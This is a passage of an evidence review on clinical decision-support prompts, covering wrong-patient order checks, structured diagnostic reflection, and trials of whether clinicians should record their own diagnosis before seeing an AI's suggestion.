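Passive displays may do about as well as retyping if they show the right thing. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,558,746 orders in a Boston emergency department where registration staff had begun photographing patients. The photograph appeared in the banner at the top of the record and required no action from the clinician. Retract-and-reorder events occurred 133 times per 100,000 orders with a photograph displayed and 186 times without one. After adjustment for differences in patients, clinicians and working conditions, the odds of such an event were 43% lower with a photograph.

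Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found a similar association among children in hospital. The adjusted odds of a retract-and-reorder event were 40% lower for patients with photographs, but the researchers could not tell whether clinicians had looked at the photographs.

| Prompt or display | What the clinician does | Reduction in events | Time added per session | Kind of study |
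|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity alert (Adelman and colleagues) | Clicks once | 16% | One click | Randomized |
| Enforced delay (Green and colleagues) | Waits, then confirms | 30% | 4.2 seconds | Before and after, with comparison groups |
| Re-entry (Adelman and colleagues) | Types initials, sex and age | 41% | 6.6 seconds | Randomized |
| Re-entry (Lombardi) | Types initials and birth year | 35% | 4.0 to 6.2 seconds | Before and after |
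| Photograph, adults (Salmasian and colleagues) | Nothing | 43% | None | Observational |
| Photograph, children (Rzewnicki and colleagues) | Nothing | 40% | None | Observational |

Salmasian and colleagues overstate their result when they say that photographs had a larger effect than earlier prompts. The difference between 43% and 41% is trivial, and the Boston figure before adjustment was only 28%. When they looked at orders across the whole hospital, the reduction was 23%. The study didn't randomly assign patients to be photographed, and the sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph. Those patients also had fewer wrong-patient orders, which would hide some of the benefit of photographs, but they may have differed in other ways that the adjustment missed.

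Even so, the photographs seriously challenge the idea that clinicians must do something to notice a mistake. People recognise faces with little effort, so a doctor who has just left a patient's bedside may see at once that the face on the screen is someone else's. For the breathless woman, the equivalent might be displaying "knee replacement 19 days ago" next to the AI's suggestion of pneumonia. The doctor would not have to look up the operation and type its date, but she would have to understand why it mattered, and somebody would have to program the software to pick it out of a long record.

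### From facts to reasons

A prompt can also ask why the doctor is placing an order. In a study described by AHRQ PSNet (2015), a US government website on patient safety, an ordering system asked clinicians to enter an appropriate diagnosis for certain drugs, which exposed some orders placed for the wrong patient. A doctor who has to say why they are ordering insulin may realise that the patient on the screen does not have diabetes. This kind of reason works much like a retyped fact because the doctor can check it against the chart.

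Meeker and colleagues tested a more open-ended kind of reason in a randomized trial published in *JAMA* in 2016. The trial included 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. It concerned antibiotics prescribed for respiratory infections that they do not help, such as colds and acute bronchitis. The researchers assigned each practice to none, one or more of three interventions for 18 months. All clinicians received education about prescribing guidelines.

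The first intervention, "suggested alternatives", displayed treatments other than antibiotics. The second, "accountable justification", asked clinicians who were prescribing an antibiotic to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If they left the box empty, the record would read "no justification given". They could avoid having either a reason or this note in the record by cancelling the prescription. The third, "peer comparison", was a monthly email comparing each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the lowest rates among clinicians.

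In practices that asked for a justification, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the prompt accounts for only about 7 percentage points of the improvement (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). The corresponding differences were 5.2 points for peer comparison and 5.0 points for suggested alternatives, but the latter was not statistically significant.

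The trial's closest comparison of passive and active confirmation was between suggested alternatives, which required no written response, and justification, which required clinicians to write a reason. The two prompts also differed in content, and their estimated effects, 5.0 and 7.0 points, were too close for the trial to establish that writing a reason worked better than seeing a list of alternatives.

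### Thinking harder, or being seen

A doctor who has to justify an antibiotic might cancel the prescription because she tries to write a reason and finds she doesn't have one. She might also cancel it because a colleague could later read a weak excuse in the record, or because cancelling is quicker than typing. All three would lower the prescribing rate, but only the first involves better reasoning.

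CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, from an infectious-disease research center at the University of Minnesota, reports on the 12 months after the trial's interventions stopped. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification practices, while it kept falling in the control practices, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap between them shrank from about 8 points to less than 2 and was no longer statistically significant.

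If writing justifications had taught doctors to reason differently about antibiotics, more of the benefit should have lasted. The prompt may still have made them think while it was in use, but the rebound suggests that a hospital would have to keep using it to maintain the benefit.

The effect of peer comparison lasted better. Prescribing in that group rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and remained significantly lower than in the control practices. Those doctors never had to give a reason and only learned how they compared with others, which suggests that concern about one's standing can change prescribing by itself. The researchers thought that careful prescribing might have become part of how these doctors saw themselves, and that doctors in the other groups might have quickly noticed when the prompts on their screens disappeared. Accountability theory, which concerns how people decide when they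 expect to justify themselves to others, would also predict some effect from a justification that others can see.

The trial can't show how much of the justification prompt's effect came from reasoning and how much from visibility, because every reason went into the record. Separating the two would take a group whose written reasons nobody else could see, and perhaps another whose prescriptions carried a visible flag but no reason. In diagnosis, if the benefit comes mainly from others seeing the reasons, doctors may write ones that are easy to defend, such as "fever, patch on X-ray", without looking any harder for a clot.

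### When the prompt will not let go

A prompt to retype a patient's initials is a mild hard stop, meaning that it blocks the clinician's action until a condition is met. Any doctor with the right chart open can meet that condition in a few seconds. In a randomized trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a much stronger hard stop with 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia. It blocked most orders that would have combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can increase warfarin's effect and cause bleeding.

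The block worked as intended. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes after 57.2% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the trial ended early because four patients had their treatment delayed, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin.

Four patients are too few to estimate how often such a block does harm, and the trial did not compare typing with clicking. But it does show a danger in judging a prompt by how many orders it stops. Some patients need both drugs even though the combination is usually a bad idea, and a prompt strong enough to stop a careless doctor can also stop one with a good reason to order them. A hospital that required a full differential diagnosis before releasing an order for a clot-dissolving drug would face the same problem with a patient who was rapidly getting worse. Letting doctors skip the prompt in an emergency would reduce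 the danger, though doctors in a hurry might also skip it on ordinary days.

### Why a differential is harder to check

Each of these prompts relied on an existing standard for judging the response, which most differential diagnoses lack. Whether the patient is Mr Johnson has a definite answer, and software can instantly compare the typed initials with the chart. Antibiotics for a cold are less clear-cut, but according to a guideline they don't help, so researchers can count a prescription as inappropriate without reopening the case. When the doctor types "pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, heart failure" for the breathless woman, her chart has no entry to compare the list with. The right diagnosis may not be known until after a scan, and even a reasonable list may omit it.

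Opening the wrong chart is also a different kind of error from missing a diagnosis. A doctor who has opened the wrong chart will usually agree that it is wrong as soon as she sees the name, so retyping works by drawing her attention to a fact she already knows. A missed diagnosis may depend on a fact she never looked for or whose importance she didn't recognise. If she believes that her patient has pneumonia, she may look at the same X-ray again, write out her reasons and become more confident.

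The wrong-patient trials therefore apply best to the factual parts of diagnosis. They give some reason to expect that a doctor who must enter the date of the last operation will notice the knee replacement more often than one who just clicks through. They provide much less evidence about whether she will then think of a clot.

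## Does spelling out a differential improve diagnosis when no AI is involved?

Doctors diagnose written cases slightly better, on average, when a structured method makes them spell out their reasoning, though several trials found no benefit. Spelling it out helps most when a case is difficult but within their knowledge, or when something has misled them beforehand. It makes little difference on easy cases, and students have done worse after reflecting on cases that were too hard for them.

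### How writing it down could help or harm

The doctor treating the breathless woman almost certainly knows that surgery can lead to blood clots. If she misses the clot, it may be because she never applied that knowledge to this patient. Having to write down alternatives could make her think of pulmonary embolism, and having to write down what doesn't fit pneumonia could make her notice that the patient isn't coughing. If she then asks herself what she would expect to find with a clot, she may go back and read the second page of the record.

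But the exercise could also strengthen a wrong first idea. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* recommends that clinicians deliberately look for evidence against their leading diagnosis, because people affected by confirmation bias weigh the evidence unevenly. A form that asked only for evidence of pneumonia would encourage this bias.

The National Academies warn that reflection could also replace a correct quick judgement with a wrong one. When an experienced doctor has already matched the patient to the right "illness script", a remembered pattern of a disease's signs and symptoms, further thought can only confirm the match or lead the doctor away from it.

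### Structured reflection, step by step

The best-studied method is structured reflection, also called deliberate reflection. Mamede and Schmidt, in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* (2023), review about 15 years of research on it, most of it their own. The doctor works through a case as follows:

1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
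3. List the findings that count against it.
4. List the findings that the diagnosis would lead one to expect but that are absent.
5. Write down an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4, then do the same for any others.
6. Rank the candidates by likelihood and choose one.

For the breathless woman, assuming that the doctor has not yet read the second page of the record, the result might look like this:

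| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Raised temperature, fast heart rate, hazy patch on X-ray | Nothing definite | Cough, phlegm |
| Pulmonary embolism | Breathlessness, sharp chest pain, fast heart rate | The patch fits pneumonia more readily | Recent surgery or immobility, a swollen leg |
| Heart failure | Breathlessness, fast heart rate | Raised temperature, sharp pain on one side | Swollen ankles, a history of heart disease |

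The last column helps her most. Once she has written "recent surgery" there, she knows to look for it, and finding the knee replacement would move pulmonary embolism up the ranking. Mamede and Schmidt give a similar example, in which a fourth-year medical student analysed the case of a 48-year-old man with attacks of breathlessness and chest tightness. The student ranked pulmonary embolism second, behind asthma, and noted that the case included no risk factors for a clot, such as immobilisation. A missing risk factor is evidence against the diagnosis in a written case, but in a hospital it may only mean that nobody has looked for it.

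The method still depends on the doctor thinking of pulmonary embolism at step 5. If she lists only bronchitis and heart failure as alternatives, she can fill in every box carefully and still not record the surgery.

### Difficult cases and misleading cues

Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, gave 16 written cases, some simple and some complex, to 42 internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) in northeast Brazil. Reflection made the residents more accurate on the complex cases but not on the simple ones. Mamede and Schmidt (2017), in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, put the gain on complex cases at close to 40% or more in this experiment and a later one. This is probably a relative gain, meaning that a resident who would otherwise have diagnosed 10 complex cases correctly would diagnose about 14.

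The later experiment included medical students as well as residents. Reflection helped the students on simple cases, which were presumably challenging enough for them, but on complex cases they did worse when they reflected than when they answered quickly. Reflection therefore seems to help when the doctor has the relevant knowledge but hasn't used it, and to do harm when a novice fills the table with poor guesses.

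A second group of experiments began by misleading the doctors. In one, described in *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents evaluated six cases, then quickly diagnosed eight more. Four of the eight resembled earlier cases but had different diagnoses. Second-year residents got these four wrong more often than the others, while first-year residents showed no significant effect. The second-years' errors are an example of availability bias, in which a recent or vivid memory makes a diagnosis seem more likely than it is. When both groups then used a structured procedure, their accuracy improved.

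In another experiment, 38 physicians read a Wikipedia article about either Q fever or Legionnaires' disease. Six hours later, they were more likely to misdiagnose cases that looked like the disease they had read about. Structured reflection brought their accuracy back to the level of physicians who had not read the article. It also corrected errors that arose when a case contained a striking but irrelevant finding or described the patient as rude or aggressive.

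These results are useful, but the comparison favours reflection. In the experiments on complex cases, the alternative was to give the best possible diagnosis as fast as possible, and most doctors don't work that way when they have a choice. A doctor who would normally think for a few minutes has less to gain from reflection. The misleading cues may also induce bias less reliably than they appear to. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports that Mamede's method failed to induce availability bias in 117 internal medicine residents.

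### Slowing down, forcing strategies and checklists

In two studies described in Mamede and Schmidt's 2017 review, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues encouraged some residents to be quick and told others to take as long as they wished and consider all the data. The two groups were similarly accurate, which suggests that careless haste doesn't cause most errors. Residents also took longer over the cases they got wrong, but this doesn't show that thinking longer causes mistakes, since hard cases take more time and produce more errors.

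Mamede and Schmidt object that the unhurried residents spent only about 20 seconds more on each case, too little to count as careful reflection. This is a fair objection to using the studies to judge structured reflection, but it doesn't justify a prompt that merely makes a doctor wait, because a hospital could hardly impose a much longer delay on every diagnosis.

Ilgen and colleagues went further and asked for written reasoning. They found that it improved accuracy in their first experiment, but they found no benefit in the second, which included almost 400 clinicians from emergency and internal medicine departments. The reflection group listed their three most likely diagnoses, then wrote down the findings that supported each one and those it did not explain. Mamede and Schmidt reply that this was the wrong order. In their procedure, the doctor begins with one diagnosis, checks it against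 the evidence, and thinks of alternatives as she notices what doesn't fit. If she lists three at the start, she may only be defending ideas she already had.

The disagreement matters for software because a form asking for a ranked differential, with evidence for and against each candidate, is closer to Ilgen's instructions than to Mamede and Schmidt's. If Mamede and Schmidt's explanation is correct, such a form may do little to improve accuracy unless clinicians first enter a single diagnosis. If it isn't, Ilgen's larger experiment is evidence against structured reflection itself. Mamede and Schmidt acknowledge that researchers still need to compare different versions of the instructions.

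In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018), Lambe, Hevey and Kelly had 186 fourth- and fifth-year students diagnose fictional cases either from first impressions or through a short or long reflection process that included alternative diagnoses and evidence for and against. Neither reflection process improved accuracy. Two years earlier, in the systematic review *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, Lambe and other colleagues had counted guided reflection among the strategies that consistently helped.

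Training doctors to catch their own biases has had weak results too. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, Sherbino found that training in cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases. The same review describes a randomized trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals taught about cognitive errors diagnosed bipolar disorder in children more accurately. But Jenkins trained them for one difficult diagnosis and tested them on cases designed around specific errors, so they had a better idea of what to look for.

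Reminders about thinking in general, given at the moment of diagnosis, have not worked any better. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) recruited medical professionals from the UK, Ireland and North America for a randomized trial using cases designed to induce bias. The tool, a mnemonic spelling "SLOW", made no difference to accuracy, according to *Diagnostic Reboot*. *Diagnostic Reboot* itself proposes that doctors deliberately start a hospital patient's diagnosis afresh, much like a diagnostic time-out, in which they pause to reconsider what they have decided, but it acknowledges that data from real hospital wards are lacking.

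The difference between the successes and the failures is clearest in studies of checklists. Shimizu and colleagues gave medical students one of two kinds. A checklist about the medical problem improved their diagnoses of complex cases, but one about their own reasoning, which asked whether a bias had affected their judgement, produced no gain. Similarly, Sibbald and colleagues found that doctors who rechecked their first interpretation of an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) improved only if they had a checklist of features to look for.

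### The average effect

The most recent overall estimate comes from Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*. They combined 29 controlled experiments, with 2,732 participants, on tools that doctors or students could use while diagnosing. The results varied much more than chance would explain, but much of that variation disappeared when they removed three studies in which participants had trained with the tool beforehand.

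The remaining studies gave an effect of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), measured as Hedges' g, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. This means an average participant using a tool would do about as well as someone at the 58th percentile without one. Staal and colleagues call this effect small but clinically important. It is an average over different tools and cases, and they could not identify any factor that made the gain larger. The claim that reflection helps mainly on difficult cases therefore depends on the individual experiments.

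Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated cases. As Mamede and Schmidt point out, the vignettes in studies of structured reflection contained all the information needed for a correct diagnosis, whereas a doctor seeing a real patient has to collect it. Reflection might help more in practice, because it can prompt a doctor to ask another question or open another page, but it might help less if a busy doctor fills in the boxes from memory.

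### Faulty reasoning or missing knowledge?

Researchers disagree about why doctors miss diagnoses they should have made. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* attributes errors largely to cognitive biases rather than to gaps in medical knowledge. The Wikipedia experiment supports this view. Reading about Legionnaires' disease did not remove anything the doctors knew about other infections, and reflection restored their accuracy without teaching them any medicine, so they must already have had the knowledge they needed.

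Mamede and Schmidt, by contrast, argue that attempts to improve reasoning are bound to fail if they don't improve what doctors know about diseases. Their view fits the failure of training in cognitive forcing, the harm to students on hard cases, and the better results of checklists about medical content. It also fits an experiment with 91 Brazilian residents, reported in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*. The residents compared diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea and received feedback, but weren't taught to recognise biases. A week later, the researchers tried to bias them towards a particular diagnosis. According to Mamede and Schmidt, the residents resisted the bias on the group of diseases they had studied.

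Hospital records cannot easily show whether a doctor missed a diagnosis because of bias or a gap in knowledge. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found diagnostic errors in 15% of patients, and failure to consider the correct diagnosis was a common problem. A doctor may fail to consider pulmonary embolism because she doesn't know that it can resemble pneumonia, or because she knows but didn't think of it, and the record would look the same in both cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute to a comparable degree, which seems more plausible than either extreme.

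Reflection may also improve knowledge over time. In one experiment, fourth-year students diagnosed six cases of chest pain or jaundice. Some gave only an immediate diagnosis, some added a differential, and some used structured reflection. The reflection group did worst on a test straight afterwards but best on new cases a week later. In another study, students who had reflected on two cases of jaundice later remembered 40% more of a text about it than students who had only listed a differential. At least for learning, setting out the evidence seems to help more than listing diagnoses.

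Teachers use self-explanation for a similar purpose. The student explains to herself, step by step, how a disease could produce the patient's findings. *A layered analysis of self-explanation and structured reflection to support clinical reasoning* traces both methods to the same theory of how medical expertise develops, and Mamede and Schmidt count self-explanation among the more successful approaches. However, explaining cases can help students learn without improving their diagnosis of the case in front of them, as the first test in the chest pain and jaundice experiment showed.

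### What this means for a prompt on a screen

If faulty reasoning is the main cause of misdiagnosis, a general prompt should work for any disease. Software with no medical knowledge could ask "What else could this be?" or warn the doctor about anchoring. If missing knowledge is the main cause, the prompt has to supply some, for example: "A clot in the lung can look like pneumonia. Has the patient had surgery in the past four weeks?" A blank field for listing possible diagnoses would help a doctor who knew this and had overlooked it, but not one who didn't know it.

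The checklist studies favour the specific question, but some doctors improve without any such help. In experiments that Mamede and Schmidt describe, requiring people to go through a case a second time worked as well as the full reflection procedure, which takes much longer. The benefit seems to come from going back to the patient's findings. In a study by Sibbald and colleagues, residents examined a simulated patient's heart, made a diagnosis and then checked it. Checking helped only if they could examine the simulator again. Software that covers the chart with a form would hide the findings the doctor most needs to see.

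Letting doctors decide when to reconsider a diagnosis would probably achieve little. When Monteiro and colleagues let physicians choose which of their diagnoses to revise, they revised only 8%, although their accuracy was around 60%. The average score of the revised diagnoses rose considerably, from 0.64 to 0.90 out of 2, but there were so few of them that the overall average rose only from 1.20 to 1.22.

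The order of the questions also matters. In studies of students reading electrocardiograms, those who had to list every relevant feature before diagnosing did no better than those who relied on resemblance to earlier examples, and they picked out more features that pointed to wrong diagnoses. Students did better if they made a quick diagnosis and then checked it against a list. This favours asking doctors for a first diagnosis before asking for the evidence. The studies don't settle whether software should suggest possible diagnoses even earlier, as Kostopoulou and colleagues have tried with family doctors.

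## Should clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's?

Doctors who record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's tend to follow the AI less often, whether it is right or wrong. They avoid some of its mistakes but also miss some of its correct advice, and the trials so far haven't shown that committing first makes their final diagnoses more accurate on average. Committing first makes the most sense when the AI is less accurate than the doctor, or when wrongly following its advice would do much more harm than wrongly ignoring it.

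### Seventy physicians, two orders

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders directly in their trial of a customised GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and most finished three or four. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis first, and the other 43 committed first. Graders, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

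The AI-first group averaged 85% and the commit-first group 82%. After adjustment for differences between cases and between physicians, the gap was 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of committing first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. Either order could therefore be slightly better, but a large average advantage for committing first looks unlikely, at least with this AI and these cases.

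The gap was wider for the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point on a four-point scale. The two groups did almost equally well at listing evidence. The 8.9-point result is fragile because it was one of several secondary outcomes, and because the test treated cases as independent although each physician contributed several. One physician's answers tend to resemble each other, so such a test can make a difference look more certain than it is.

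Still, there are reasons to think the difference is real. The AI proposed seven next steps, and the physicians needed only three. Those who saw the list first could pick from it before writing anything, while those who had already answered had to drop one of their own steps to adopt one of the AI's. The physicians who answered first may also have received less independent advice, since the AI's answers overlapped more with theirs once it had read them.

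Physicians in the commit-first group took a little longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 in the AI-first group, but the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers left out the six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure on every case, the commit-first average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. But all six came from the commit-first group, so leaving them out undoes some of the balance that randomization created.

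### What the 75% baseline measures

The AI-first group scored 9.9 points higher, and the commit-first group 6.8 points higher, than the 75% that physicians scored with conventional resources. That 75% comes from the commit-first physicians' own first answers, before they saw the AI's, not from a separate control group.

This makes the gain from AI harder to judge. The physicians knew they would have another chance, so they may not have polished their first answers. Their second answers also came after a second look at the case, which Mamede and Schmidt report can improve a diagnosis even without AI. But the baseline is close to the median of 74% that physicians with conventional resources scored on the same cases in an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, so the first answers were probably not unusually careless.

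The trial was also too small to settle whether the order matters. Everett and colleagues planned for enough cases to detect a 10-point difference between the groups, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of 3 points. Even the 10-point figure is optimistic, because they calculated it from the number of cases rather than the number of physicians.

A bigger limitation is that the AI was usually right. Everett and colleagues report that it scored between 87% and 90% without a physician, and they planted no errors in its advice. The main purpose of committing first is to protect doctors from bad advice, and the doctors in this trial received little of it. They took part in December 2024 and January 2025, using the version of GPT-4 available then. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes on the same cases, which would favour AI-first on average, though the remaining mistakes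 might be harder to notice.

The AI's advice sometimes made physicians' answers worse. After the commit-first physicians saw it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The same comparison isn't possible for the AI-first group, because those physicians didn't record their own answers before seeing the AI's.

### Following a red triangle

Imaging studies show more clearly how order affects deference. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked them to mark each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's assessment and could then change them.

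Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the commit-first group. The difference is small because most findings were absent and nearly everyone marked them absent. When the AI flagged a finding as present, radiologists agreed 71% of the time if they had seen the flag from the start and 65% if they had answered first.

The flag was a red triangle that appeared when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Findings at 59% and 60% hardly differ apart from the triangle, so comparing findings just below and just above the threshold helps show the triangle's effect. In the AI-first group, radiologists marked 20% of findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it. In the commit-first group, the figures were 25% and 40%. The triangle therefore seems to have influenced both groups, with about twice as large an effect in the AI-first group.

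Whether this helped depended on whether the AI was right. For the findings on which radiologists could be expected to agree, so that the correct answer was fairly certain, the results were:

| | AI-first accuracy | Commit-first accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Committing to a diagnosis first lowered radiologists' scores by two points when the AI was right and raised them by four when it was wrong. These differences are rough because few radiologists took part. Taken at face value, they mean that seeing the AI's diagnosis first gives a better average score whenever the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. At exactly two thirds, the AI is right twice as often as it is wrong, so the two-point losses and four-point gains balance.

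The commit-first radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They probably should have revised more. Each finding was either present or absent, so whenever a radiologist and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The AI's overall accuracy was 94%, the commit-first group's was 90%, and they ended up disagreeing on 11% of findings, so the AI must have been right in about two thirds of those disagreements.

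Everett's physicians were more willing to revise their answers, perhaps because they had to decide explicitly whether to keep them and usually had a table comparing them with the AI's. So how much a doctor gains from the second step may depend on both what she has to do with the AI's answer and when she sees it.

Two other results complicate the case against AI-first. On findings that needed immediate care, radiologists agreed with the AI's flags about equally often in either order (67% and 65%), so the extra deference was mainly on less serious findings. The AI-first group was also more inclined to ask a colleague when it disagreed with the AI, wanting a second opinion on 22% of the serious findings that the radiologist saw but the AI had not flagged, compared with 9% for the commit-first group. Seeing the AI's answer early may have made some radiologists doubt themselves and seek help,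 as well as making others follow the AI.

The first of these results may not apply to the case of the breathless woman. The radiologists had a form that listed every finding, so they had to consider the dangerous ones regardless of what the AI suggested. If the AI suggests only pneumonia, nothing on the screen prompts the woman's doctor to consider a clot.

### Skin diseases and the meaning of "deferential"

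A larger experiment found a similar pattern among primary care physicians, though the evidence is weaker than its publicity suggests. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 physicians to diagnose 12 skin conditions from photographs. The physicians could give up to three diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Every physician answered twice, to keep the effort equal between the two groups. The commit-first group answered alone and then with the AI's suggestion, while the AI-first group answered with the suggestion and then reconsidered after it disappeared from the screen.

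By the second round, the order made no detectable difference to accuracy. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from about 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other. The order also made no detectable difference to accuracy among 623 members of the public who did the simpler task of deciding whether a mole was cancerous.

Xu and colleagues then counted "deferential" participants, those who answered correctly only when the AI was correct. Showing the AI's suggestion first increased their share in most conditions. The largest increase among physicians, 19 percentage points, came when a language model explained the suggestion.

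The 19-point increase represents only three or four people, because the experiment split the 153 physicians among four kinds of explanation and two orders, or about 19 physicians per combination. The label "deferential" is also misleading in such a hard test. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician with that success rate who ignored the AI completely would still have about a 78% chance of misdiagnosing both of two photographs that the AI also got wrong. If she got some of the others right, she would count as deferential. Because physicians were randomly assigned, this problem should affect both orders equally, so it doesn't explain away a difference between them, but it does make the measure very noisy.

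*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, claims that the order mattered almost as much as who was evaluating the AI's advice. The preprint's accuracy results don't support such a strong claim. They could mean that physicians who saw the AI's advice first followed more of it, both good and bad, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

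Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a possible next step in which the user gives a diagnostic hypothesis first and the AI then points out other conditions to consider. This idea is sensible, but the experiment tested an AI that gave its own best diagnosis regardless of what the physician had written.

### Where the idea came from, and what users thought of it

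The case for making people commit before they see an AI's advice draws heavily on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which applied cognitive forcing to AI assistance with food substitutions. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the experiment found that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first. But cognitive forcing also lowered their trust in the AI and their willingness to work with it.

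Other experiments with lay people have been less encouraging. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which making a prediction before seeing the AI's improved performance only marginally. They also cite an earlier experiment of their own, in which they found that the order had no effect on anchoring or performance.

The veterinary radiologists disliked committing first too. Those who did so called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. On a seven-point scale, they rated its contribution to their speed at 2.5, compared with 4.2. Yet both groups spent about the same time per image, just over three minutes on average. The second step may have felt slow because it meant reopening a case the radiologist considered finished. With only 19 participants, some of these differences could be due to chance.

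Everett's physicians had no such complaint. About 95% in each group said they would use the system in their daily work. They had volunteered for a study of AI, and 98% of the commit-first group also enjoyed using the system, so their enthusiasm may not be typical. Still, the result suggests that doctors will put up with committing first if the system's response seems useful enough.

### Suggestions that arrive early

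In trials by Kostopoulou and colleagues, general practitioners gained more from diagnostic suggestions shown early than from suggestions shown late, which counts against a rule of always committing to a diagnosis first. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura et al., 2021) also cites earlier work in which physicians who received support early were highly accurate.

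A likely reason is that a doctor's first ideas affect what she looks for. If she sees "pulmonary embolism" on the screen before she talks to the breathless woman, she may ask about recent operations and examine the patient's legs. If she has to record her own diagnosis first, she sees the suggestion only after she has taken the history, examined the patient and left the bedside. She can still go back, but she may feel that the diagnosis is settled, as the radiologists apparently did.

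Most of the experiments on order can't detect this drawback, because they left doctors with nothing more to collect. Everett's written cases already included the history, examination and test results, and the X-rays and skin photographs were complete from the start. Doctors who committed first therefore lost nothing by waiting.

What the software shows probably matters too. An early list of possible diagnoses can widen a doctor's search, while a single early diagnosis, such as pneumonia, may narrow it. A hospital could show the doctor a list of conditions to consider at the start of the visit, ask for her differential, and then reveal which diagnosis the AI favours. None of the trials described here tested that sequence.

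An AI's list of possible diagnoses can still mislead doctors. Harada and colleagues gave 22 physicians 16 written cases, with two minutes for each, and showed half of the physicians an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case. In that group, 70.2% of the diagnoses that physicians wrote down were on the AI's list, compared with 55.1% in the other group. The list included the correct diagnosis in only eight of the 16 cases. In the other eight, 56% of the diagnoses written by physicians who saw the list were still on it.

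In the same experiment, all 11 physicians in the AI group had the list available from the start, but most of the residents and senior doctors said they came up with their own diagnoses before looking at it. Most of the interns said they looked at it soon after reading the case. The list also had less effect on the senior doctors than on the others. Doctors can commit to a diagnosis in their heads without software that requires it, but the least experienced may be the least likely to try.

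### Measuring how far a doctor moves

When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how strongly advice affects it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The AI's estimate is 40%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its estimate. If she moved away from the AI's estimate, to 15%, the weight would be negative. If the AI's estimate were also 20%, the weight would be undefined, because there would be no difference between the two estimates.

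Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions* that people typically move their estimates about 30% of the way towards advice. General practitioners who estimated cancer risk with an AI moved further, 54% of the way on average.

A high weight isn't necessarily a sign of overreliance. If the doctor's errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the AI this weight:

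best weight = (doctor's typical error)² / [(doctor's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If the doctor and the AI are both typically off by 10 points, the best weight to give the AI's estimate is 0.5. If the doctor is typically off by 15 points and the AI by 10, the best weight is 225/325, or about 0.69. So a doctor who weights the two estimates equally when the AI is more accurate is relying on it too little.

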